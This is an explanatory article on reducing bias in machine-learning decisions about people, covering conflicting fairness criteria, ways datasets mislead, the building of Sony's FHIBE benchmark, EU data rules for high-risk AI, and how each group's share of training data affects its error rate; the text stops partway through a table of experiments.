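# Representative training data and invariance to protected attributes as ways to reduce bias in machine-learning decisions about people

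## How a model trained on records comes to treat groups differently

Machine-learning systems help to decide who receives a loan, a job interview or a hospital scan, and to identify people from photographs. Such a system can make more mistakes about one group than another, or grant one group favourable decisions less often. A group here means the people who share a value of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the decision should not depend, either because the law forbids it or because the people who run the system do not want it to. The textbook chapter *Classification* lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories protected by United States law. Differences between groups can arise without anyone intending them, both from the records the system learns from and from the rule it uses to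 learn.

### Training on labelled examples

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each past loan in its records provides one labelled example, which combines the facts the bank had at the time of the application, such as income, debts and years in the same job, with a label showing whether the borrower repaid. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns those facts into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the numbers so that high scores go, as far as possible, to the loans that borrowers repaid. The bank then approves new applicants whose score exceeds a cut-off. The best cut-off is one half if refusing a good borrower costs the bank exactly as much as accepting a bad one, and higher if accepting a bad one costs more.

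To adjust the numbers one needs a measure of how wrong the model is. On a single example this measure is the loss, which in the simplest case equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, where x stands for the facts and y for the label:

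average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This formula weights groups only by their size. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 examples come from one group and 50 from another, and that the model errs on 4% of the first and 40% of the second. The average error is then 5.8%, which looks low, but worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy in the group for which the model does worst, is only 60%. Training does little to correct this, because cutting the small group's error from 40% to 10% would lower the average by only 1.5 percentage points, and cutting the large group's error by about 1.6 points would lower it just as much.

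The average can also hide a change over time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later, the lender has retrained the model or serves a different regional mix of applicants. Overall accuracy has held steady, but the gap between the groups' approval rates has grown past the level that would have blocked the launch. The lender receives no alert because nobody was measuring the gap.

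### One lending model and three ways to judge it

To say that a model treats groups differently, we have to choose a quantity to compare. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and that we know who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 54 | 21 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 40 | 70 |
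| Approved, among those who would not repay | 8 | 7 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 28% |
| True positive rate | 54/60 = 90% | 21/30 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 20% | 7/70 = 10% |

The base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers it approves. A lender that looked only at accuracy would notice little difference between the groups, since the model is correct in 86% of cases for group A and 84% for group B.

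Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. This model's rates are 62% for group A and 28% for group B, a gap of 34 percentage points. Narla adopts a convention common in fairness research that a gap of less than 10 points is broadly acceptable. American employment regulators use a ratio instead, and count a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 45% of group A's, well below that threshold, although US lending law does not adopt the four-fifths rule.

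Equalised odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, that compares only true positive rates. The lending model fails both criteria. It refuses 30% of good borrowers in group B and 10% in group A, and it is twice as likely to approve a bad borrower in group A as one in group B.

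Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, if a lender who could foresee every outcome approved 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, parity would forbid this even though every decision was correct. Second, parity permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They point out that this can happen without ill will when the lender has little training data on the second group. Equalised odds avoids both problems, but it needs reliable outcomes, and a real lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, observe that one can check parity without knowing anyone's true outcome, which helps to explain why many legal and professional frameworks rely on it.

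The third common criterion is that a decision or score should mean the same thing in each group. Among the applicants the model approves, 87% repay in group A (54 of 62) and 75% in group B (21 of 28), so approval is a weaker sign of repayment in group B. When the model outputs a probability, this criterion is usually calibration within groups, which means, for example, that about 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 should repay.

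### Why the criteria conflict

Equalised odds requires a model to approve the same share of good borrowers in both groups, and the same share of bad borrowers. If more people repay in one group than in the other, such a model will approve a larger share of that group, which violates demographic parity, unless its decisions are unrelated to repayment. Approved borrowers in the other group will also be less likely to repay, because fewer of the applicants there are good borrowers, unless the model makes no mistakes.

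The arithmetic is short. A group's approval rate equals its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remaining share times the false positive rate. Give group B the same rates as group A, 90% and 20%, and the lender approves 27 good borrowers and 14 bad ones, or 41% of the group against 62% of group A. Equalised odds now holds. Parity still fails, and only 66% of group B's approved applicants repay. In general, under equalised odds,

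gap in approval rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

which in this case is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if the two rates on the right are, and in the latter case the lender might as well toss a coin. Bargh and colleagues reach the same two exceptions.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) covers all three pairs of criteria in their strict forms, which apply to the whole distribution of scores. It proves that when base rates differ, a score that satisfies both parity and equalised odds carries no information about the outcome, only a perfect score satisfies both equalised odds and sameness of meaning, and no score satisfies both parity and sameness of meaning. The paper traces the dispute over these criteria to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. The dispute revived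 in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Both claims can be true because they concern different criteria. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that a calibrated score can give people with the same outcome the same average score in both groups only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

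It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate fairness, showing that a score that nearly meets their conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions. But *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities and found many models that nearly met several criteria at once. The two results can be reconciled because the size of the conflict depends on how much the groups' base rates differ. With base rates of 33% and 30%, the formula above gives a gap in approval rates of about two percentage points, which few people would worry about. With 60% and 30%, the conflict is unavoidable for any model worth using, and someone has to decide which criterion to relax.

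### Four ways in which a dataset can mislead

The example so far has assumed that the base rates are correct. But a model learns only from records, which can be misleading in several ways. The simplest is that they include too few members of a group. A speech recogniser trained on thousands of speakers from the capital and a dozen from a remote valley has little data from which to learn the valley's vowels. More recordings of the same kind from the valley would help.

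Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, describe three other mechanisms that can cause errors even in a model that fits its training data perfectly. They distinguish a person's true condition, which nobody observes directly, from the recorded label. They also divide the inputs into features caused by the condition, such as the lesion in a photograph of skin, and features associated with the group, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features don't help predict the label once the condition features are known. Any of the following mechanisms makes a dataset biased in this sense.

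The same condition looks different in the records of different groups. A fifty-year-old and a twenty-two-year-old may be equally reliable borrowers, but the older one has decades of card payments on file, while the younger one has only ever paid rent, which the file omits.

**Prevalence** differs when the condition being predicted is more common in one group than in another. For example, if members of one group hold most of the steady jobs in a town, a larger share of them will repay their loans.

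People who annotate records label the same condition differently across groups. For example, one branch of a bank might record a "default" after one missed payment, while another branch, which serves a different neighbourhood, waits for three.

None of these is unfair in itself. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, pairs a legitimate medical example of each with an illegitimate one. Its rough test is to imagine an unbiased setting where the model might be used and ask whether the difference would remain.

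| Mechanism | A difference the model should use | A difference it should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Breast cancer appears differently in men and women because breast density differs | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease seems in each racial group |
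| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software that extracts labels from radiology reports works better in one language than in another |

The records alone are not enough to distinguish the two columns. They show that 30 of 100 applicants in group B repaid. That may be accurate, or 45 may have repaid by the standard the bank applied to group A, with a stricter branch recording 15 of them as defaulters. The records would be the same in either case, and standard training would produce the same model from them. In the first case, the lower score is accurate, whatever one thinks of the circumstances behind it. In the second, the model has learned the branch's stricter treatment of group B. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) concludes that every method for reducing bias, and every metric for measuring it, relies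 on some assumption about how the records were produced.

The choice of criterion also depends on whether the model ought to use the differences in the records. If it ought to, *No Fair Lunch* recommends measures of the equal-opportunity kind, which take the recorded outcomes as correct. If the differences ought to disappear, a good result on those records may mean little, and the paper favours demographic parity. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two criteria is therefore about the data.

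Hardt and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and gave each group its own cut-off, so the lender must know every applicant's group when making a decision. A developer can also intervene earlier, in three ways. The first is to change the data, by collecting more records from some groups or giving existing records different weights. The second is to train for invariance, by penalising the model during training when its output, or the internal numbers used to compute it, depend on the protected attribute. The third is to simply delete the attribute from the inputs, which is known as fairness through unawareness. Hardt and colleagues call this ineffective because other inputs, such as a postcode, can carry the same information.

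## What a representative dataset is and how one is built

A developer who changes the training data to reduce bias usually aims for a "representative" dataset. The word has at least three meanings. It can mean that each group's share of the data matches its share of the population, or that the data include the same number of people from every group. It can also mean that the data include enough people from each group to train a model and test it on that group, whatever the group's share. A dataset can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

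### Matching shares, equal numbers and sufficient numbers

Statisticians first thought of a representative sample as one that matched the population's proportions. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace this idea to Anders Kiaer, a Norwegian statistician who proposed in 1895 to use samples instead of full counts and thought of a good sample as an "approximate miniature" of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman helped establish a more flexible method, stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups (strata) and draws people at random within each. The sampler can draw more heavily on some groups than on others, then use weights to restore the true proportions, as long as each person's chance of selection is known. Chasalow and Levy observe that Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method rather than the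 sample, so a sample could over-represent some groups on purpose and still support accurate statements about the population.

The usual reason for a lopsided sample is that some groups are small. Suppose group A makes up 90% of a population, group B 9% and group C 1%, and a tester measures a model's error on a dataset of 10,000 people. Suppose also that the true error rate is 10% in every group. The measured rate will differ from the true one by chance, and the typical size of that difference is the standard error:

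standard error = √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / number of people)

If the shares match the population's, group C supplies 100 people, and the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A measured rate of 10% would then be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%. Two other designs compare as follows.

| Design | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching shares | 9,000 people, 0.3 points | 900 people, 1.0 point | 100 people, 3.0 points |
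| Equal numbers | 3,333 people, 0.5 points | 3,333 people, 0.5 points | 3,333 people, 0.5 points |
| At least 900 from each group | 8,200 people, 0.3 points | 900 people, 1.0 point | 900 people, 1.0 point |

Setting a minimum of 900 cuts the standard error for group C to a third and barely raises group A's. A sample with matching shares would need 90,000 people to achieve the same standard error for group C. The table understates the errors a developer would face, because most of the data is needed for training. If only a fifth remains for testing, a sample with matching shares has 20 people from group C and a standard error of 6.7 points for that group.

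Using equal numbers from each group also has a drawback, because the plain average no longer describes the population. If the model errs on 4% of group A, 6% of group B and 10% of group C, its error in the population is 4.2%, but the average over an equal sample is 6.7%. Weighting each group's error by its share of the population corrects the measurement. The best allocation for training still depends on how quickly each group's error falls as its data grow.

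In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) call a sample whose shares match the population's a "reflection" of it. They use "coverage" for a sample that includes the population's variety but not its proportions, so the term applies to both of the other designs in the table. They reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At one conference, 61% of the papers appealed to coverage and 14% to matching shares. At the other, the figures were 84% and 31%. Twelve papers simply asserted that their data were representative.

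The researchers also tested how the choice of sample affects a model's predictions. From census records on 195,665 working Californians, they drew training samples of about 31,000 people and fitted a model that predicts income from age, education, race, hours worked and five other facts. One type of sample matched the state's shares by age, sex and race. Another favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. Native Americans make up 0.9% of the records. The departure from demographic parity between them and white people was 0.24 with the matching sample and 0.16 with the unusual one, where 0 is perfect parity. The average squared error was about 5% higher with the unusual sample. But when the models were applied to the 49 other states and Puerto Rico, the one trained on unusual people did better in 41 of the 50 places. The smaller parity gap means that predicted incomes for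 the two groups became more alike, which doesn't show that predictions for Native Americans became more accurate. The result for other states is a better argument for coverage, because developers often use a model on people who differ from those in its training data.

No sample can match the population on every variable at once, an ideal that Chasalow and Levy call impossible. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard needed 54 strata to match on just sex (two categories), race (nine) and age (three), and each further characteristic multiplies that number. Calling a dataset representative therefore means little without saying whom it represents, in which respects and for what purpose.

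### How Sony built a dataset for testing

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Sony's research arm, Sony AI, gives an unusually detailed account of building such a dataset. The dataset, called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers can use it to test whether systems that detect faces, compare faces or locate people in photographs work equally well for different groups.

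Building a representative dataset starts with defining the population it should represent. A hospital that wants to predict its patients' outcomes needs data on people like them, which existing collections may lack. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an investigation in which 71% of the studies that trained clinical models on US patients used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states supplied none. FHIBE has no single target population, because developers might use a vision system anywhere. Its designers aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry.

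Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity, because people are less likely to make their gender identity public, and for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* shows that participants had to name a region, such as Africa, could add a subregion, such as Western Africa, and could give several answers. They also chose their skin type from the six on the Fitzpatrick scale. Dermatologists devised that scale to predict how skin reacts to sunlight, and it divides light skin more finely than dark skin. The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten shades, including more dark ones than the Fitzpatrick scale.

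Developers often use skin tone as a stand-in for race or ancestry. Xiang and colleagues found much larger performance gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one of them. The difference is partly arithmetic, since averaging subgroups into larger groups can only shrink the gaps or leave them unchanged. Still, testing by skin tone alone would not have revealed those gaps.

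Someone also has to assign each person to a category. FairFace, a dataset that Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo published in 2021, has 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr, roughly balanced across seven racial categories. Paid annotators chose each person's category by looking at the face. Xiang and colleagues object that such guesses can entrench stereotypes and that wrong ones can harm people. FHIBE relies on participants' own reports, though nobody can verify those from a photograph. An onlooker's guess may even be the more relevant label if the worry is that people treat someone according to the race they perceive.

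Recruitment then moved the dataset away from its design. Sony hired vendors to find participants, and the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) says that participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. They could not live in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, or in four states with some of the strictest US laws on biometric or personal data (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington). Of the resulting images, 44.7% come from Africa, home to less than a fifth of the world's people, and 4.4% come from Europe. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. FHIBE therefore neither matches each group's share of the population nor includes equal numbers from each group. But it helps fill a gap left by COCO, a widely used older dataset in which only about 3% of images come from Africa and 89% come from high-income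 countries.

FHIBE also has too little data for some comparisons. Age group, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone together divide the images into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. By the formula above, an error rate of 10% measured on nine images has a standard error of 10 points. This understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes independent cases and FHIBE has about six images per main participant. Xiang and colleagues considered only groups of at least ten people when they looked for the best and worst results.

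People also have to appear in comparable situations. Systems that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the difference in one system to how much of the body was visible. Among images showing most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. A dataset perfectly balanced by skin tone can therefore still mislead a tester if one group's bodies are more often partly hidden.

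Each participant signed a consent form that covered the publication of their images, the processing of biometric information and the transfer of data to the United States. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then deletes their data, issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one, with a target of 30 days. Sony can't undo publications or software that others have already derived from the images. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that.

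The last step is documentation. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that dataset builders state the purpose and target population, the kind of representativeness they sought, how they sampled, and how far the result fell short. Hutiri and Hoag do much of this for FHIBE, including which groups have too few members. They also state that FHIBE is for evaluation only, except that users may train models on it to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. Users may not infer a participant's race or gender, or evaluate systems for law enforcement, emotion recognition or certain high-risk uses in areas such as education, work and immigration. A company that screens job applicants by video would therefore need other test data.

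### Objections to collecting more data from under-represented groups

Some critics distrust the categories because one such as "African ancestry" covers people with very different appearances and histories, and a system may work well for the category as a whole while failing some of them. Finer categories help, but they soon contain too few people, as FHIBE's median of nine images shows. Chasalow and Levy point out more generally that any claim of representativeness treats the members of a category as interchangeable for some purpose, which is always an approximation and often contested. Xiang and colleagues respond by also recording physical features and conditions, such as hairstyle, eye colour and lighting, so that a tester can look directly for the cause of an error.

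Another objection is that people from groups with too little data have to supply more of it, and so take on risks that others do not. FHIBE's recruitment messages warned participants that strangers might use their photographs for deepfakes or to impersonate them. Consent and good pay partly answer this objection. But pay at many times the local minimum wage may lead people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, although low pay would hardly be fairer.

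Much of the distrust comes from how data was collected in the past. In 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that workers for a Google contractor, who were recording faces to help a phone recognise dark skin better, had approached homeless people in Atlanta and offered them five-dollar gift cards. Some workers said their managers had told them to hide that they were recording faces. More often, researchers have taken photographs from the web without asking anyone. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 earlier datasets, most of which drew on such photographs. Only four mentioned consent, and the creators of seven well-known ones have withdrawn them, usually without giving a clear reason. Altered copies of withdrawn datasets still circulate.

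FHIBE shows that a company can avoid these practices, but doing so is expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318 of them, or roughly $30 per published image. That excludes about $450,000 in fixed costs and the time of 25 staff. At the same rate, a training set of a million images would cost $30 million, and many vision models need far more than a million. Xiang and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to do this at the scale that training requires. For now, FHIBE is better evidence that developers can test for bias ethically than that they can train on representative data ethically.

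The objection about surveillance is harder to meet with better procedures. More photographs of a group can make face recognition more accurate for its members, which makes them easier to track. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge a concern about the "hypervisibility" of some marginalised groups, and suggest that a developer may not always need more photographs of them. For example, three face-comparison systems were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced the gap to greater variety in hairstyles. A developer could make the system robust to changes of hairstyle without recruiting more women. This works only when testers can find such a cause, and it doesn't restrict how people use the improved system. FHIBE's ban on evaluating law-enforcement tools addresses that use, but only for those who keep to the contract.

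### What EU law requires

The European Union legally requires representative data for high-risk AI systems, including tools for screening job applicants and assessing borrowers. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the datasets used to train and test these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the groups on whom the system is meant to be used, and the data must reflect the place and setting of use. Developers must also identify gaps in the data, check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases.

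The article does not define "sufficiently representative" or give any numbers. Because it ties the standard to the purpose and to the groups affected, it seems closest to requiring enough people from each group. On that reading, groups would not need to be equal in size, but a dataset that matched each group's share of the population would be hard to defend if it had only 20 people from a small group available for testing.

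These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

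To check for bias, a developer usually has to know people's protected attributes. EU data protection law restricts the use of the most sensitive ones, including ethnic origin, religion and health, but not age or sex. The original Article 10 contained an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers restored the strict test, according to law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies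 had recommended this in January, the National Law Review reported.

Six conditions apply. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The organisation must limit reuse of the data and protect them with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document access to them, and keep them from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The deletion rule fits a single audit better than continuous monitoring. A lender that deleted its applicants' ethnic data after the first audit would have to collect such data again to notice a gap that opened later, as in Narla's credit example.

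The new Article 4a already applies, so developers may use sensitive data to detect bias before Article 10 requires them to check for it. Article 4a expressly creates no duty to check systems outside the high-risk class.

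## How a group's share of the training data affects its error rate

The best allocation, meaning the share of the training set that comes from each group, depends on why the model makes mistakes about each group and how quickly more examples reduce them. A thousand extra examples may halve one group's error rate and leave another's unchanged, so a training set with equal numbers from every group isn't necessarily the best one.

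### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into three parts. One is noise, the error that arises when, for example, two loan applicants have identical files but only one repays, so no model can tell them apart.

Now suppose the bank takes a majority vote of all its models on each applicant. Bias is the error that arises where this vote differs from the best prediction the file allows, for example because every model fits a straight line to a curved relationship. (This is a narrow statistical sense of the word, with no suggestion of prejudice.) Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the vote, each having learned from a different chance mix of borrowers. For any group,

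error = noise + bias + variance

and therefore, for any two groups,

gap in error = gap in noise + gap in bias + gap in variance

These sums are exact for squared errors. For right-or-wrong decisions, the noise and variance terms have to be weighted, because a model that disagrees with a mistaken majority vote happens to be right.

More examples reduce variance, but a small group may have few examples even in a sample of the recommended size. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* discusses a model that predicts acute kidney injury, for which a standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients. A random sample of that size would contain about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients. A more flexible model reduces bias, though it usually has more variance and so needs more examples. Only new variables reduce noise. If a bank's files describe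 salaried workers' finances well but market traders' finances badly, adding a million files of the same kind won't make the traders' repayments easier to predict.

Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model that already makes the best possible predictions can equalise their errors only by predicting worse for someone. Making groups more equal by worsening results for some and improving them for none is called levelling down. Some methods do this by randomising some predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider unjustifiable in clinical work. They recommend looking for missing examples and variables before constraining a model.

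In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish discrimination inherent in the data from discrimination that comes from developers' choices. They found that, on standard datasets, the best existing fairness methods were already effective at removing the second kind.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on three prediction tasks, one of which was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year using Adult, a dataset of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. The researchers left sex out of the inputs and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Among people who earned $50,000 or less, it wrongly labelled 11.1% of the men and 3.3% of the women as high earners.

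Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of missed high earners by 40%. By extending the curves of error against training-set size, the researchers estimated that unlimited data would reduce this gap to about 4 percentage points but leave the gap in false positives at about 8 points. Unequal noise in the data for men and women may explain why the second gap would remain. One method's estimate of the lowest achievable error was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women.

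The gap in missed high earners was especially wide among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, using finer job categories would help more than adding people to the training data.

The intensive-care study used a model to predict which of 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital would die there, based on notes written in the first 48 hours of each stay. The model did best for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the total, and worst for patients in the "other" category. If a shortage of examples were the main cause of error, it should have done best for White patients, the largest group. Death rates don't explain the pattern either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates but the model's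 error rates for them were very different.

| Group | Patients | Died in hospital | Error rate for cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30.2% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21.6% |

Some gaps between groups narrowed as the training set grew. But the researchers estimated that more data would not help for cancer patients, and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

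The book-review study had the opposite result. The researchers predicted readers' ratings, from one to five stars, using the text of 13,244 reviews of books by popular authors. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The average squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of men's books. Adding reviews in the same proportions lowered both errors, but the gap remained. The researchers then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. With equal numbers, the errors still differed, but the error for women's books was now far lower than the error for men's. A shortage of reviews of women's books therefore seems to explain the original gap.

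The extended curves deserve some caution. For the book reviews, they imply that unlimited data would reduce the squared error to about 0.001, or a typical mistake of three hundredths of a star. It's hard to believe that the text of a review determines its rating so precisely. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true noise, and the test illustrated how hard it is to estimate noise this way. The results they got by adding reviews of women's books are better evidence, because they require no extrapolation.

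### When more data widens a gap

The results in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhioua and Binkytė, 2023) seem to contradict those of the book-review study. Zhioua and Binkytė trained models on Dutch census records from 100 men and between 2 and 100 randomly chosen women. The gaps between men and women in true positive rate, false positive rate and overall error all grew as the number of women rose. The same happened when they kept 100 women and added men. The gaps shrank when they added only women with the favourable outcome, but that misrepresents how often women have it.

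Splitting each group's error into noise, bias and variance shows how more data can widen the gap between groups. Suppose group A has 10% noise and 1% variance, group B has 5% noise and 4% variance, and neither has any bias. Their errors are 11% and 9%. If more examples cut group B's variance to 1%, its error falls to 6%, and the gap grows from 2 points to 5 even though neither group's error has risen.

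Zhioua and Binkytė also found that sex had more influence on the predictions as the data became more balanced. With a hundred women in the training data instead of a handful, a model can learn more about how outcomes differ between the sexes and apply that difference. These training sets had at most 200 people, so the results are weak evidence about datasets of many thousands, but they are a good reason to track each group's error as well as the gap.

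### A formula for a group's error

Chen and colleagues modelled each group's error as a function of its own number of examples. But a model can also learn about one group from another. When they trained a separate model for each group in early tests, the error rose in both. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for this shared learning:

error in group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

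Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate by training models on samples of different sizes.

The σ term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples reduce. This part starts larger when σ is larger, and p determines how fast it falls. Doubling n_g halves the term if p is 1 and cuts it by 29% if p is 0.5. The τ term is the part that examples from any group reduce, at a rate set by q. δ is the error that remains even with unlimited data, which consists of noise and any model bias that more data can't remove.

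If a lender trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero, because no group's records help another. If group membership has no bearing on repayment, and the model reflects this, σ is zero and it doesn't matter whose records the lender collects. Many cases lie in between. Suppose income and debt affect repayment the same way in both groups, but one group repays more often at every level of income. Every record then helps estimate the effects of income and debt, but only a group's own records help estimate its baseline repayment rate. For such a linear model, Rolf and colleagues derive an error with one part that shrinks as 1/n_g and another that shrinks roughly as 1/n.

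### The allocation that minimises average error

Suppose a developer can afford n examples and wants the lowest average error in the population. Let γ be a group's share of the population, so that the average weights each group's error by its γ. The τ and δ terms stay the same however the developer divides the n examples. Only the σ terms matter, and one more example from a group lowers the average error by about

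p × γσ² / n_g^(p+1)

If this quantity were larger for one group than for another, the developer could reduce the average error by taking one more example from that group and one fewer from the other. At the best allocation it must therefore be equal for all groups. That makes n_g^(p+1) proportional to γσ², and so

best share of the training set is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

When p = 1, the exponent is one half. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ as the majority, the two groups' shares of the sample should be proportional to √0.1 = 0.316 and √0.9 = 0.949, so the minority should supply 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949) = 25% of the sample. If the minority's σ² were four times the majority's, it should supply 40%.

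The following table gives the error from the σ term alone for a training set of 1,000, with σ² = 20 for both groups.

| Minority's share of the training set | Minority's error | Majority's error | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (matches the population) | 20.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 25% (best for the average) | 8.0% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 50% (equal numbers) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

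Even a developer who cares only about the average error can therefore do better by giving the minority more than its population share of the sample. When the minority makes up 10% of both the population and the sample, one more example from it lowers the average error nine times as much as one more from the majority. Rolf and colleagues prove that, if σ is the same for every group, any group no larger than the average group should supply at least its population share of the training data.

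How far a group's best share of the training data exceeds its share of the population depends on the exponent p. For a 10% minority, the share that minimizes average error is 19% when p = 0.5 but only 14% when p = 0.2. Rolf and colleagues later estimated p from real data and obtained values from about 0.02 to 0.54. A developer who wants good results for the minority therefore can't count on average error to justify a large share, and may have to aim for worst-group accuracy directly.

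The formula also assumes that every example costs the same. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) considers a developer with a fixed budget and several sources of data at different prices. When the aim is to estimate averages, the best plan is to buy the data that gives the largest "effective sample size" within the budget, and a computer can find that plan efficiently.

### Experiments on five datasets

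Rolf and colleagues tested how a group's share of the training data affects error on five datasets, each with two groups. They kept the total number of training examples fixed, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and repeated each setting ten times.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the subject of a picture moves by air or land | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
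| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 or over, younger patients | 4,092 |
| Goodreads | A reader's rating of a book | History, fantasy | 50,000 |
| Mooc | Whether an online student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less, more education | 3,897 |
| Adult | Whether someone earns over $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 |

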